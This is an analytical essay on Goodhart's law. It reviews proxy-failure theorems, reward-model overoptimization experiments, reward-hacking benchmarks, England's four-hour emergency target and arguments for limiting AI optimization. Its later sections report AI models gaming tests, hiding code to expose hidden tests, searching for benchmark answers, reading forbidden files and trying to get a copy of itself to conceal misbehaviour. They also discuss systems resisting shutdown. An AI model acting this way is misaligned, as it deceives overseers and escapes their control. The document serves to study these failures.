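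*Photons = Tokens* (2026) comes close to doing this. It applies the additive model to AI benchmarks and calls the share of the gain that comes from noise "pure gaming". But nobody in the model games anything, because the noise is there before anyone selects, and true ability rises with the score. The paper also asserts that optimization will distort any proxy for beneficial AI behaviour, which doesn't follow from a model in which selection leaves the proxy's relationship to the goal unchanged.

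Majka and El-Mhamdi have a category called "no Goodhart", so not every proxy has to count as an instance of the law. The category requires the goal to approach its maximum while the correlation among those who pass stays above zero. But in the benign case the correlation shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so the case meets their formal definitions of both "benign" and "no Goodhart".

The labels are useful if the people who use them also report whether the goal rose. Otherwise, the labels make it easy to assert a strong claim and, when challenged, retreat to a weaker one that the equations support.

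### A fixed budget

Another kind of model leaves out noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that somebody values. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and a robot raises it as far as resources allow. In the paper's example, a website's owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. Overall value rises for a while, flattens out, and then falls.

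They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

That isn't necessarily bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. In an example from Neth, x + y can be at most 5, the goal is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Assume that neither x nor y can be negative. Each unit of x that the optimizer gives up allows another unit of y, which adds twice as much to the goal. Maximizing the proxy therefore leads to five units of y and none of x, which is the best possible result even though the proxy omits the value of x. So the claim that every imperfect proxy eventually fails is false if it covers every conceivable proxy.

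Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition to guarantee harm, and Neth calls it Compactness. Take all the states that are feasible with the available resources and reach a given level of the goal. Compactness requires that, whatever the level, going far enough in any direction leads out of this set, to states that are either infeasible or too bad. If Compactness holds and the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough, fully optimizing the proxy pushes the goal below any level you choose.

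Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. His example has two non-negative attributes, x and y. The budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20, the goal is x + y, and the proxy is x. For the department, x might be the quantity of papers and y their depth. The highest possible total is about 6.64, with x and y both at about 3.32. But the optimizer ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, wherever it starts.

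Neth considers starts at (3, 3) and (2, 2). The table adds a start at (0, 0) and shows the highest total reached if the optimizer uses up any spare budget before it cuts y.

| Start (x, y) | Total at the start | Highest total on the way | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The goal, the budget and the proxy are the same in every row. From (3, 3), the goal ends below its starting level. From (2, 2), it ends below its peak but slightly above its starting level. From (0, 0), it never falls.

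Compactness holds throughout, so it is too weak to guarantee that optimization leaves a department worse off than before. The theorem guarantees this only if y can fall far enough. If depth could fall to −1, for instance, the total would end at about 3.29, below both 4 and 6. In the example, depth can't go below zero, which keeps the department that starts at (2, 2) from ending up worse off.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose the head converts her totals into scores between 0 and 1, with a higher score for a higher total. She would rank every outcome as before, and the proxy would fail in the same way. But Compactness would no longer hold, so something else must make the proxy fail.

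Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in any affordable state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present state.

Minimal Balance holds in all three rows, because the best total needs a y of about 3.32. It guarantees only that full optimization misses the best outcome. The department that starts from nothing can miss it without ever getting worse. Actual Balance holds only at (3, 3), where the present total of 6 is higher than any the department could achieve with no depth. It guarantees that the goal ends below its starting level.

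Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it amounts to the claim that the state the optimizer ends up in is worse than the present one. But the head can judge whether it holds without running a bonus scheme, by asking whether any number of papers the department could realistically produce would make up for having no depth at all. Neth thinks the condition is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. One neglected attribute is also enough to satisfy it, and most real goals have many.

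These results describe only where optimization ends, and Neth stresses that they don't show how long it takes to get there. They also assume an optimizer that controls everything. A bonus scheme has far less control, because staff who care about their subject will probably keep writing some deep papers whatever the scheme pays.

The resource model allows some efficiency gains, although a reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* complained that it rules them out. A department at (2, 2), for example, can improve both attributes at once. But the model fixes the budget. If better software raised the limit from 20 to 100, x alone could reach about 6.63, and even the department that started at (3, 3) would end up ahead.

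Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a suitable proxy can succeed if the robot has to leave the omitted attributes as they are. From (3, 3), the robot could then raise x to 3.58 and would have to stop there, at a total of 6.58. But people often omit attributes because they can't measure them, which makes it hard to check that the robot has left them alone.

### Room for improvement

*Constructing Goodhart* explains where a start like (3, 3) might come from. Harm becomes likely once every further gain requires a trade-off, which economists call Pareto optimality. Organizations tend to end up there because everyone immediately agrees to changes with no drawbacks, leaving only the changes that people argue about.

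In the example with x and y, these are the states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is exactly 20. Even there, harm doesn't have to begin at once. A department at (2, 4) writes few but deep papers. If it pursues quantity, its total rises from 6 to 6.64 before falling to 4.25.

A comment below the essay gives a reason why such a proxy looks good at first. While there is spare budget, raising x raises the total without reducing anything else, so anyone who collects data then will find x an excellent guide to the goal. Years of success in a department with time to spare are therefore weak evidence about what will happen once its staff are fully occupied.

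### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a more recent theorem about AI systems much more capable than people. A robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen objective would probably cause disaster by rearranging the world to suit that objective. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, if a proxy contains less than a minimum amount of information about the goal, a system that maximizes the proxy perfectly will fall below a chosen safety level, which can be as high as what the random robot would achieve.

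This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the chance that the system could bring about any given outcome, because the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes for the system to be able to achieve at least one. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the system has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any given outcome, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. The proxy then needs at least about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

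Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes with equal value, and argue that this changes little because similar outcomes are probably about equally achievable. A critic could dispute this, because a system that manages an electricity grid might nearly always find *some* way to keep the lights on. Keeping the lights on would then be far easier than achieving any one detailed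 version of that outcome, and the minimum would be much smaller.

They describe their result as a formalization of Goodhart's law. But in the same paper they prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy improves on the starting level if the system optimizes it gently enough, however little information designers can convey about the goal. They call this Goldilocks' Law. They don't calculate how gentle the optimization must be, so this result has the same gap as the sceptic's claim that every useful proxy works under light enough pressure.

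### What someone could check in advance

These theorems assume different conditions, so they don't contradict one another. But a defender of Goodhart's law can easily choose one after seeing the outcome. If a proxy succeeds, the defender can say that its errors must have had light tails, and if it fails, that they must have had heavy ones. To predict anything, the defender has to find out which conditions hold, and do so before the target is in place.

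Researchers can partly check the tails without measuring the goal, because heavy-tailed errors usually give the proxy a heavy tail too. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 chatbot answers with one of them. The scores mostly followed a nearly normal distribution, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extremely high scores. If a chatbot gave the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time, it would diverge from its original behavior by more than 13 nats, but its average score would rise by only a few hundredths of a point. This is some evidence that the two models have light tails, though Kwa and colleagues warn that future models may differ.

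But a sample can easily miss rare errors. In the database example, someone who audits 500 applicants has a 61% chance of finding every count correct. The head would then have no warning that hiring the applicant with the best count out of 10,000 would get her a typical applicant.

Independence is harder to check because doing so requires measuring the goal itself, at least for a sample. Outside experts could grade some applicants' research and see whether the count is less accurate for weak researchers than for strong ones. They would need to include applicants with very high counts, since those are the ones the head will hire.

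Some guarantees need neither independence nor light tails. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* mentions a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that limits the gap between proxy and goal. The theorem uses the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outcomes much more heavily than KL divergence does.

A similar limit applies to hiring. If the head accepts the top fraction α of applicants by count, their average discrepancy can exceed the whole pool's by at most √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations of the discrepancy, which is three for the top tenth. Suppose the standard deviation is two papers, and the applicants she accepts average 15 papers more than the pool. Discrepancy can account for at most six of those 15 papers, so their research is worth at least nine papers more than the pool's average. For the top hundredth, the limit rises to almost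 ten standard deviations, so the guarantee weakens as she becomes more selective. She also needs a reliable figure for the standard deviation. An auditor who missed the database's errors would estimate it as zero, when it is about 18,000 papers.

That calculation, like the additive models above, treats the discrepancy as fixed before anyone selects. This is reasonable for applications from people who didn't know how the head would judge them, but much less reasonable for a bonus scheme, which can change the discrepancy.

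## What happened in experiments where the law could have failed?

Theorems show what follows if a proxy's errors have heavy tails, or if the goal depends on a balance between several things. They can't show how often either is true, so researchers have to measure that. Many of the best-known examples prove that a proxy can fail, but not that proxies usually do, because the people who collected them were looking for failures. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells two of them: a simulated boat that drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race, and a digital claw that fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball it was supposed to grab.

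In a fair test, researchers measure the goal separately from the proxy, try several levels of pressure, and choose their cases before they know which ones will fail. A department head who judges research only by counting papers can't tell when the count rises but the research doesn't improve. If she tries only one size of bonus, she can't tell whether a larger one would help or harm research. If she studies only departments that had a scandal, she will conclude that bonuses cause scandals.

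### Random rewards in small worlds

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) came close to this standard in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by having a computer generate the cases. In one type of problem, an agent moves around a grid of up to 14 by 14 squares and earns a reward that depends on the square it enters. For each problem, they drew two sets of rewards at random and treated the first as the goal. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from almost identical to the goal to almost unrelated to it.

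They measured optimization pressure on a scale from 0, where the agent acts at random, to 1, where it earns as much proxy reward as possible. They tested 27 levels up to 0.99. Across 30,400 data points, performance on the goal fell below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments.

If the share had been close to zero, it would have been hard to treat such falls as a normal result of optimization. Because the share was below 100%, it contradicts the claim that every imperfect proxy eventually fails, at least for these problems. Weak optimization can't explain the result, because the agents had almost reached 1, the top of the scale.

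Karwowski and colleagues describe the falls as common but not universal. In one heading, though, they call them pervasive, which seems strong for one experiment in five. The one-in-five figure depends on their mix of proxies, and would presumably have been higher if more of the proxies had been far from the goal. It includes any drop from the peak, however small, so an agent that ended slightly past its best counts the same as one that ended worse than it began.

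The best predictor of a fall was the angle between the proxy and the goal, which works like the angle between two compass directions. Suppose a farmer wants a walker to get as far north as possible, but pays him for how far north-east he gets. The walker makes progress in both directions until he meets a fence that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east, on a bearing of 110°. If he follows it to the right, every 100 metres takes him 42 metres further north-east, but also 34 metres back south. Had the farmer paid for a direction only 10° east of north, the walker would have earned more by following the fence to the left, which would also have taken him further north.

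In the experiments, the fences are limits on how an agent can divide its time among squares and actions. Each time the agent reaches a fence, it changes direction, and its score on the goal may start to fall. Researchers can estimate the angle between the proxy and the goal before optimization begins, for example by asking experts to judge a sample of the agent's behaviour. The explanation that a proxy points too far from the goal could therefore turn out to be wrong, unlike the explanation that it wasn't really a proxy.

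Karwowski and colleagues also designed a rule for stopping early. It assumes that the angle between the proxy and the true goal is no larger than some known limit, and stops the agent as soon as performance on any goal within that limit might begin to fall. The rule prevented every fall in performance on the true goal, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of problem, partly because it also stopped agents whose proxies would have kept working.

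### Measured turning points

Language models are harder to test because nobody can write down what makes an answer good. So in 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model's score as the goal. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Then they optimized a language model for a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

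The gold score rose at first and later fell as Gao and colleagues increased best-of-n sampling to 10 nats, their strongest test. It could have kept rising over that whole range. The fall rules out, for these reward models, the mildest mathematical version of the law, which assumes independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike any the smaller reward models had learned from. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

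The fitted curve for reinforcement learning was d(α − β ln d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its slope is zero, and the goal returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β). Since d grows by a factor of e between these points, the KL divergence grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. On the best-of-n curve the factor is only 4. A developer who overshoots the peak with reinforcement learning can therefore go further past it, relative to where the peak was, before the result is worse than not optimizing at all.

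The turning point came later for larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, β shrank as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. As an invented example, if α/β is 2 for a small reward model, the turning point comes at about 7.4 nats. If a larger one has the same α and a β one fifth lower, it comes at about 20 nats. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

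The experiment's weak point is that its goal was itself a model. The gold model and the smaller proxy models had the same basic design, so they may have shared errors that human judges would not have made, and the proxies may have looked safer than they were. The set-up also leaves out any gap between what human judges choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

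In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study the effect of training data, which the earlier experiment had not described cleanly. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers, or about 8 nats. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, that curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, but the results for the larger reward models favoured the square root of the logarithm.

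They also proved a ceiling of this shape. The average gain can't exceed σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where:

- σ is how much the quality of answers varies,
- K is the pressure in nats,
- M is the number of comparisons, and
- p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data's part of the ceiling by only about 37%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further pressure doesn't raise the ceiling.

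A ceiling stops the goal from improving but doesn't make it decline. In part of the proof, the proxy is the best estimate of each answer's quality that the data allow. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected quality, so in this model a decline like the one in 2022 can occur only if the reward model falls short of the best estimate. The experiments measured how high the peak was, not how steep the decline was after it. They also involved no human judges, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and full training runs as future work.

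Gao and colleagues had suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested reward models that write out their verdicts, also using a learned model as the goal. Larger reward models again gave better results, even when they were larger than the language model they were training. But those that reasoned before giving a verdict usually gave worse results in training, although they were more accurate on fixed sets of answers. Some half-trained reward models also worked better than fully trained ones. A developer therefore can't tell from a reward model's accuracy alone how much pressure it will withstand.

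A large reward model is also not always more robust than a small one from another developer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs made up of a good answer and a bad answer written to earn an undeservedly high score. On average, the models scored the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. When the bad answer simply left out expressions of doubt, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. Because the bad answers were written to exploit the models, these figures don't show how often ordinary optimization would find such answers.

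*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n sampling. That class can't include cases with normal, independent errors. So far, the experiments with learned reward models support a quantitative version of the law, in which the turning point depends on how good the proxy is, but they don't show that every proxy has a turning point.

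### Do more capable systems exploit a wrong reward more?

Campbell's wording compares high-stakes targets with low-stakes ones. AI researchers often make a similar comparison between more and less capable systems, and expect the more capable ones to find more ways to exploit a wrong reward.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the law with nine deliberately wrong rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

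In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks let a car join the motorway, which briefly slowed the cars already on it. Large networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were on the motorway and didn't have to slow down, but average journey time also rose because the stopped car made no progress.

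Pan and colleagues designed the rewards to be wrong, so five out of nine does not estimate how often proxies fail in general. But they also reported the proxies that did not fail. In the Atari game, they rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the goal. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer, and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

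The count of five also depends on what they assumed the goal was. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as a failure because the goal was to keep costs down for a patient who could barely afford treatment, but it would be a success for a patient who cared only about health.

Another Atari reward kept tracking the goal as the networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, performance on the goal rose and then fell. Someone who had explained the first result by saying that this proxy hadn't been optimized hard enough would have been right.

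METR, an evaluation group, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's language model o3 exploited the test in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a second set, perhaps because the model could see exactly how the program would score it, though the tasks may also have been harder. Asking the model not to cheat made little difference. On one task, Rogero notes, it cheated 80% of the time with the original instructions and 95% of the time when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

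Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave many models the same tasks. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 83.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |

The exploit rate doesn't rise with ability here, and the two best models didn't cheat at all. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's model trained on rule-based rewards, had the highest rate on the benchmark, 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls this pair suggestive. Comparing these two models is closer to a fair test than the table is, because they come from the same family and differ mainly in how much optimization they went through. But this is only one pair, and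 the survey draws no general conclusion about scale from differences between unrelated models.

Other comparisons disagree about whether more capable models exploit tests more or less. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding models could see only some of the tests for a program. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that exploitation fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. Rogero cites two studies that mostly found the opposite. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, generally found more exploitation in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, whose tasks a model can pass only by cheating, found the same general pattern, except among Claude models.

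Results from the newest models don't settle the question either. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, seem to cheat less. A third-party summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Reward Hacking*, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, and an outside tester caught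 it using a security flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

If more capable models cheat less, the reason may be that developers trained them not to cheat, rather than that capable models are naturally more honest. Task difficulty also affects the results. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models on twenty tasks, three times each, and found attempts to cheat on all but two of the tasks. More of the models tended to cheat on harder tasks, so a benchmark that is hard for a weak model and easy for a strong one could make the strong one look more honest than it is. Cheating is also hard to identify. In one task, every model inspected the system's build settings, which looked suspicious until the researchers considered that the task was to repair the build.

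Low rates could also mean that models have learned to hide their cheating. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But if low rates are taken as evidence of hiding and high rates as evidence of cheating, no rate can count against the claim. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoided this problem by putting known loopholes into 21 text games, so that researchers could check whether a model had used one. How often a model cheated in one setting didn't predict how often it cheated in another.

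These results therefore contradict the simple claim that more capable models exploit their rewards more often. Most of them fit a narrower claim, that exploitation increases with reinforcement learning, visible scoring rules and tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and researchers could test this claim on the next model. A higher exploit rate also doesn't necessarily mean more harm to the goal, since a model that cheats on 5% of tasks may still write much better programs than one that never cheats.

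### Ten years with the same photographs

For most of a decade, researchers chose image-recognition methods by their accuracy on the same public test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They wanted methods that could recognize photographs in general, but a method could also be chosen because it happened to suit those particular ones. Researchers therefore had good reason to expect that the test results would overstate accuracy on new photographs.

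In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by following the original procedure and tested existing methods on them. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the methods that did best on the old photographs also tended to do best on the new ones, and a gain of one point on the old photographs usually went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If years of competition had fitted methods to the old photographs, the newest methods should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably just a little harder.

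The same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. Competitors could check their progress against one set of data as often as the rules allowed, but a second set, used only once, decided the winner. Roelofs and colleagues compared the rankings on the two sets and found little evidence that competitors had fitted their entries to the first. This is an unusually fair test, since nobody picked the competitions for having gone wrong, and they often offered prize money.

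Both studies contradict Strathern's universal wording. The test scores became targets and remained good measures of which methods were better, although the ImageNet scores overstated how accurate those methods would be on new photographs.

More recent benchmarks have done worse. Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, the newer collection of software problems. Rogero recounts that the reviewing model judged that Opus had looked up a known solution in 63% of its successes instead of working one out. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes guessed which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answers online. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times.

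Cheating can also make a result almost impossible to interpret. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of these figures as reliable. Strathern's wording fits this case well, since the measure was no longer good. But nothing suggests that the model's real ability had fallen, and METR thought the model was roughly as capable as the best models of the time.

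The difference from 2019 is probably access to the answers. Kaggle competitors saw only their scores, so even hundreds of submissions revealed little about the test data. A language model may have been trained on the solutions, and one with internet access can search for them. How often people have used a test may therefore matter less than whether the test-taker can get the answers. An examiner can check that beforehand. In *SpecBench*, nearly every model did well on the visible tests, but the hidden tests still separated the strong models from the weak ones.

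### Four hours in an English emergency department

Targets for people are harder to test, because researchers can't rerun a hospital under different levels of pressure. The best-documented case may be England's rule that emergency departments must discharge, admit or transfer nearly all patients (98%, later 95%) within four hours of arrival. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, managers could be fired for missing the target. At nine hospitals described by NEJM Clinician, the share of patients who left the emergency department within four hours ranged from 76% to 95% before the target and from 86% to 99% after it.

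The target was clearly a proxy, since no health minister would have welcomed faster departures if more patients had died. It also seemed likely to go wrong, because doctors trying to meet it might send patients home too soon, or admit people who didn't need a bed to get them out of the department.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) measured the effect of England's four-hour emergency department target on deaths as well as waiting times. Without a deadline, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one minute to the next, but departures bunched just before the four-hour mark. The researchers compared the actual pattern with a smooth curve to estimate how long the affected patients would otherwise have stayed. The target had shortened their time in the department by 21 minutes and led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them.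 Mortality was 14% lower.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research organization, estimates this at about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. Each extra year of life in good health cost between £20,000 and £30,000, about what the National Health Service normally considers worth paying.

These figures are estimates of what would have happened without the target, and they depend on the smooth curve being drawn correctly. It is also unclear whether deaths fell because patients waited less or because doctors admitted more of them. According to VoxEU, mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits had shortened most, not in those with the largest rise in admissions. This suggests that the shorter waits saved lives, but can't prove it.

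Other evidence makes that explanation plausible. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) cites a study of two years of English records, which found that waits well beyond four hours led to more deaths among admitted patients. Black used the study to argue against a plan to abolish the four-hour target, which critics had called arbitrary. The results of Australia's version of the target are less encouraging. A study of 16 hospitals there found less overcrowding, but Open Forum reports that the target's effect on deaths within 30 days was still unsettled.

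The English case supports part of Campbell's claim, that important indicators distort the processes they monitor. Staff moved patients because of the four-hour deadline, and admitted some who would otherwise have gone home. Whether the case supports Strathern's wording depends on what "good measure" means. The share of patients who left within four hours became a worse guide to the typical wait, since a hospital could improve it by hurrying only the patients close to the deadline. But raising that share seems to have saved lives, so this was not a proxy failure.

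The mortality figures contradict the inference that the target made outcomes worse because it distorted the measure. Someone who had looked only at the bunching and the extra admissions would probably have drawn that inference, called the target a clear example of Goodhart's law and recommended scrapping it. The figures don't contradict the claim that every proxy fails under enough pressure. A two-hour target with the same penalties might well have done harm, and these figures can't rule that out because England never imposed one.

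## What would the law have to predict to support an argument about AI?

The English health service could judge its four-hour target by the results. Arguments about advanced AI usually concern levels of optimization that nobody has applied yet, so their proponents have to explain why a proxy that works now would stop working later. A version of Goodhart's law helps them only if it predicts when, or how often, this happens.

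### From an imperfect objective to a limit

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and colleagues argue that developers must limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI systems. The table breaks their argument into six steps.

| Step | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective | A standard breakdown of training errors | A model with no error of any kind |
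| The objective never captures everything the developer wants | An argument from the vagueness of human preferences | A complete formal statement of someone's goal |
| Large discrepancies can make further optimization useless or harmful | Theorems about particular probability distributions | A mistake in the proofs |
| The harmful case is a plausible default | Judgement | Evidence that large errors are rare or bounded in real systems |
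| Nobody can locate the turning point in advance | An inference from the vagueness of the goal | Successful forecasts of turning points |
| The harm will include losing control of the system | A disputed theory about what capable systems tend to seek | Capable systems that keep accepting correction under strong optimization |

Few people would deny that training is imperfect. A neural network can represent only some functions, it learns from a finite sample, and training stops before finding the best settings. Each of these limits causes an error, and Maier and colleagues point out that a model would satisfy its objective only if all three errors were zero. But some of these errors may make a system safer. Training that stops well short of the highest proxy score applies less optimization pressure and may not reach the turning point.

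Other errors have little to do with proxies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends checking whether a failure came from the objective, from what the system learned, or from how it carried out the task before blaming the objective. A chatbot that adds up a bill wrongly has probably just made a mistake, and more optimization might fix it.

The case for misspecification is also strong. People's preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases undecided. Maier and colleagues add that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function, a consistent way of scoring outcomes. This makes it harder to write down what she wants. It also makes the theorems harder to apply, because in them the goal is a number that can correlate with the proxy.

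Maier and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems are "proven for specific distributional families". Heavy tails alone aren't enough to make a system worse than one nobody optimized. The errors also have to depend on the goal in a damaging way.

Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" because a general-purpose objective leaves many things unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow in any of them. That is a good reason to think large errors are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are. They also hold that nobody can know the discrepancy's tail because nobody can write down the goal, which would mean that nobody can know the tail is heavy.

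In one of their examples, reasoning models told to beat a chess engine often exploited flaws in the software around the game once they inferred that they couldn't win fairly. This shows that current systems can exploit a discrepancy. But researchers report such cases because something went wrong, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

### Some bad proxies, or all of them?

A more recent theorem comes from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026). The paper supposes developers can guarantee that an AI system agrees with people about the value of almost every possible state of the world, and considers whether the system could still cause a disaster once it optimizes hard enough.

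In their example, an AI system controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. A system that assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1 is right about three quarters of the states, but it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, and one such mistake is still enough. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible states form a continuous range, even a very strict test of this sort always lets some disastrous value function through.

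But they prove only that such a value function exists. They say nothing about how likely training is to produce it, and they describe the one in their continuous proof as "not particularly natural". Estimating that likelihood would require knowing which value functions training favours. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that it favours simple ones, but note that the answer would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

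So the theorem shows that at least one nearly accurate proxy is disastrous, but the argument for a limit requires that many or most of them are.

### The unlocated turning point

The argument depends most on the premise that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Maier and colleagues conclude from this premise that optimization needs a limit. The same premise also lets defenders of the law reply, whenever a system succeeds, that it was not optimized hard enough.

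The premise can be tested. For reward models, Gao and colleagues fitted curves that predict where the goal will peak. Aouad and colleagues go further and derive a rule for choosing the limit, under which the allowed KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. If forecasts like these kept succeeding, the turning point would be predictable for at least one important class of proxies.

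Maier and colleagues could reply that these experiments used a large model's score as the goal, and that nobody has such a score for what people really want. That is fair, but it means the premise depends on how well people can measure the goal, and their measurements may improve.

Even a correctly predicted fall wouldn't establish the last step, loss of control, because a chatbot that gets worse at answering questions doesn't necessarily become harder to switch off. For that step, Maier and colleagues rely on instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different aims will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. They acknowledge that some philosophers, including David Thorstad, dispute how inevitable this is.

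### The case for stopping anyway

Maier and colleagues can answer that they are recommending caution, which doesn't require a forecast. In a short summary of the paper, they describe it as a case for being "very cautious about pushing optimization too far". A developer who stops too early can resume when she knows more, but one who loses control of a system may not get another chance. If the second mistake is that much worse, she shouldn't wait for proof before stopping.

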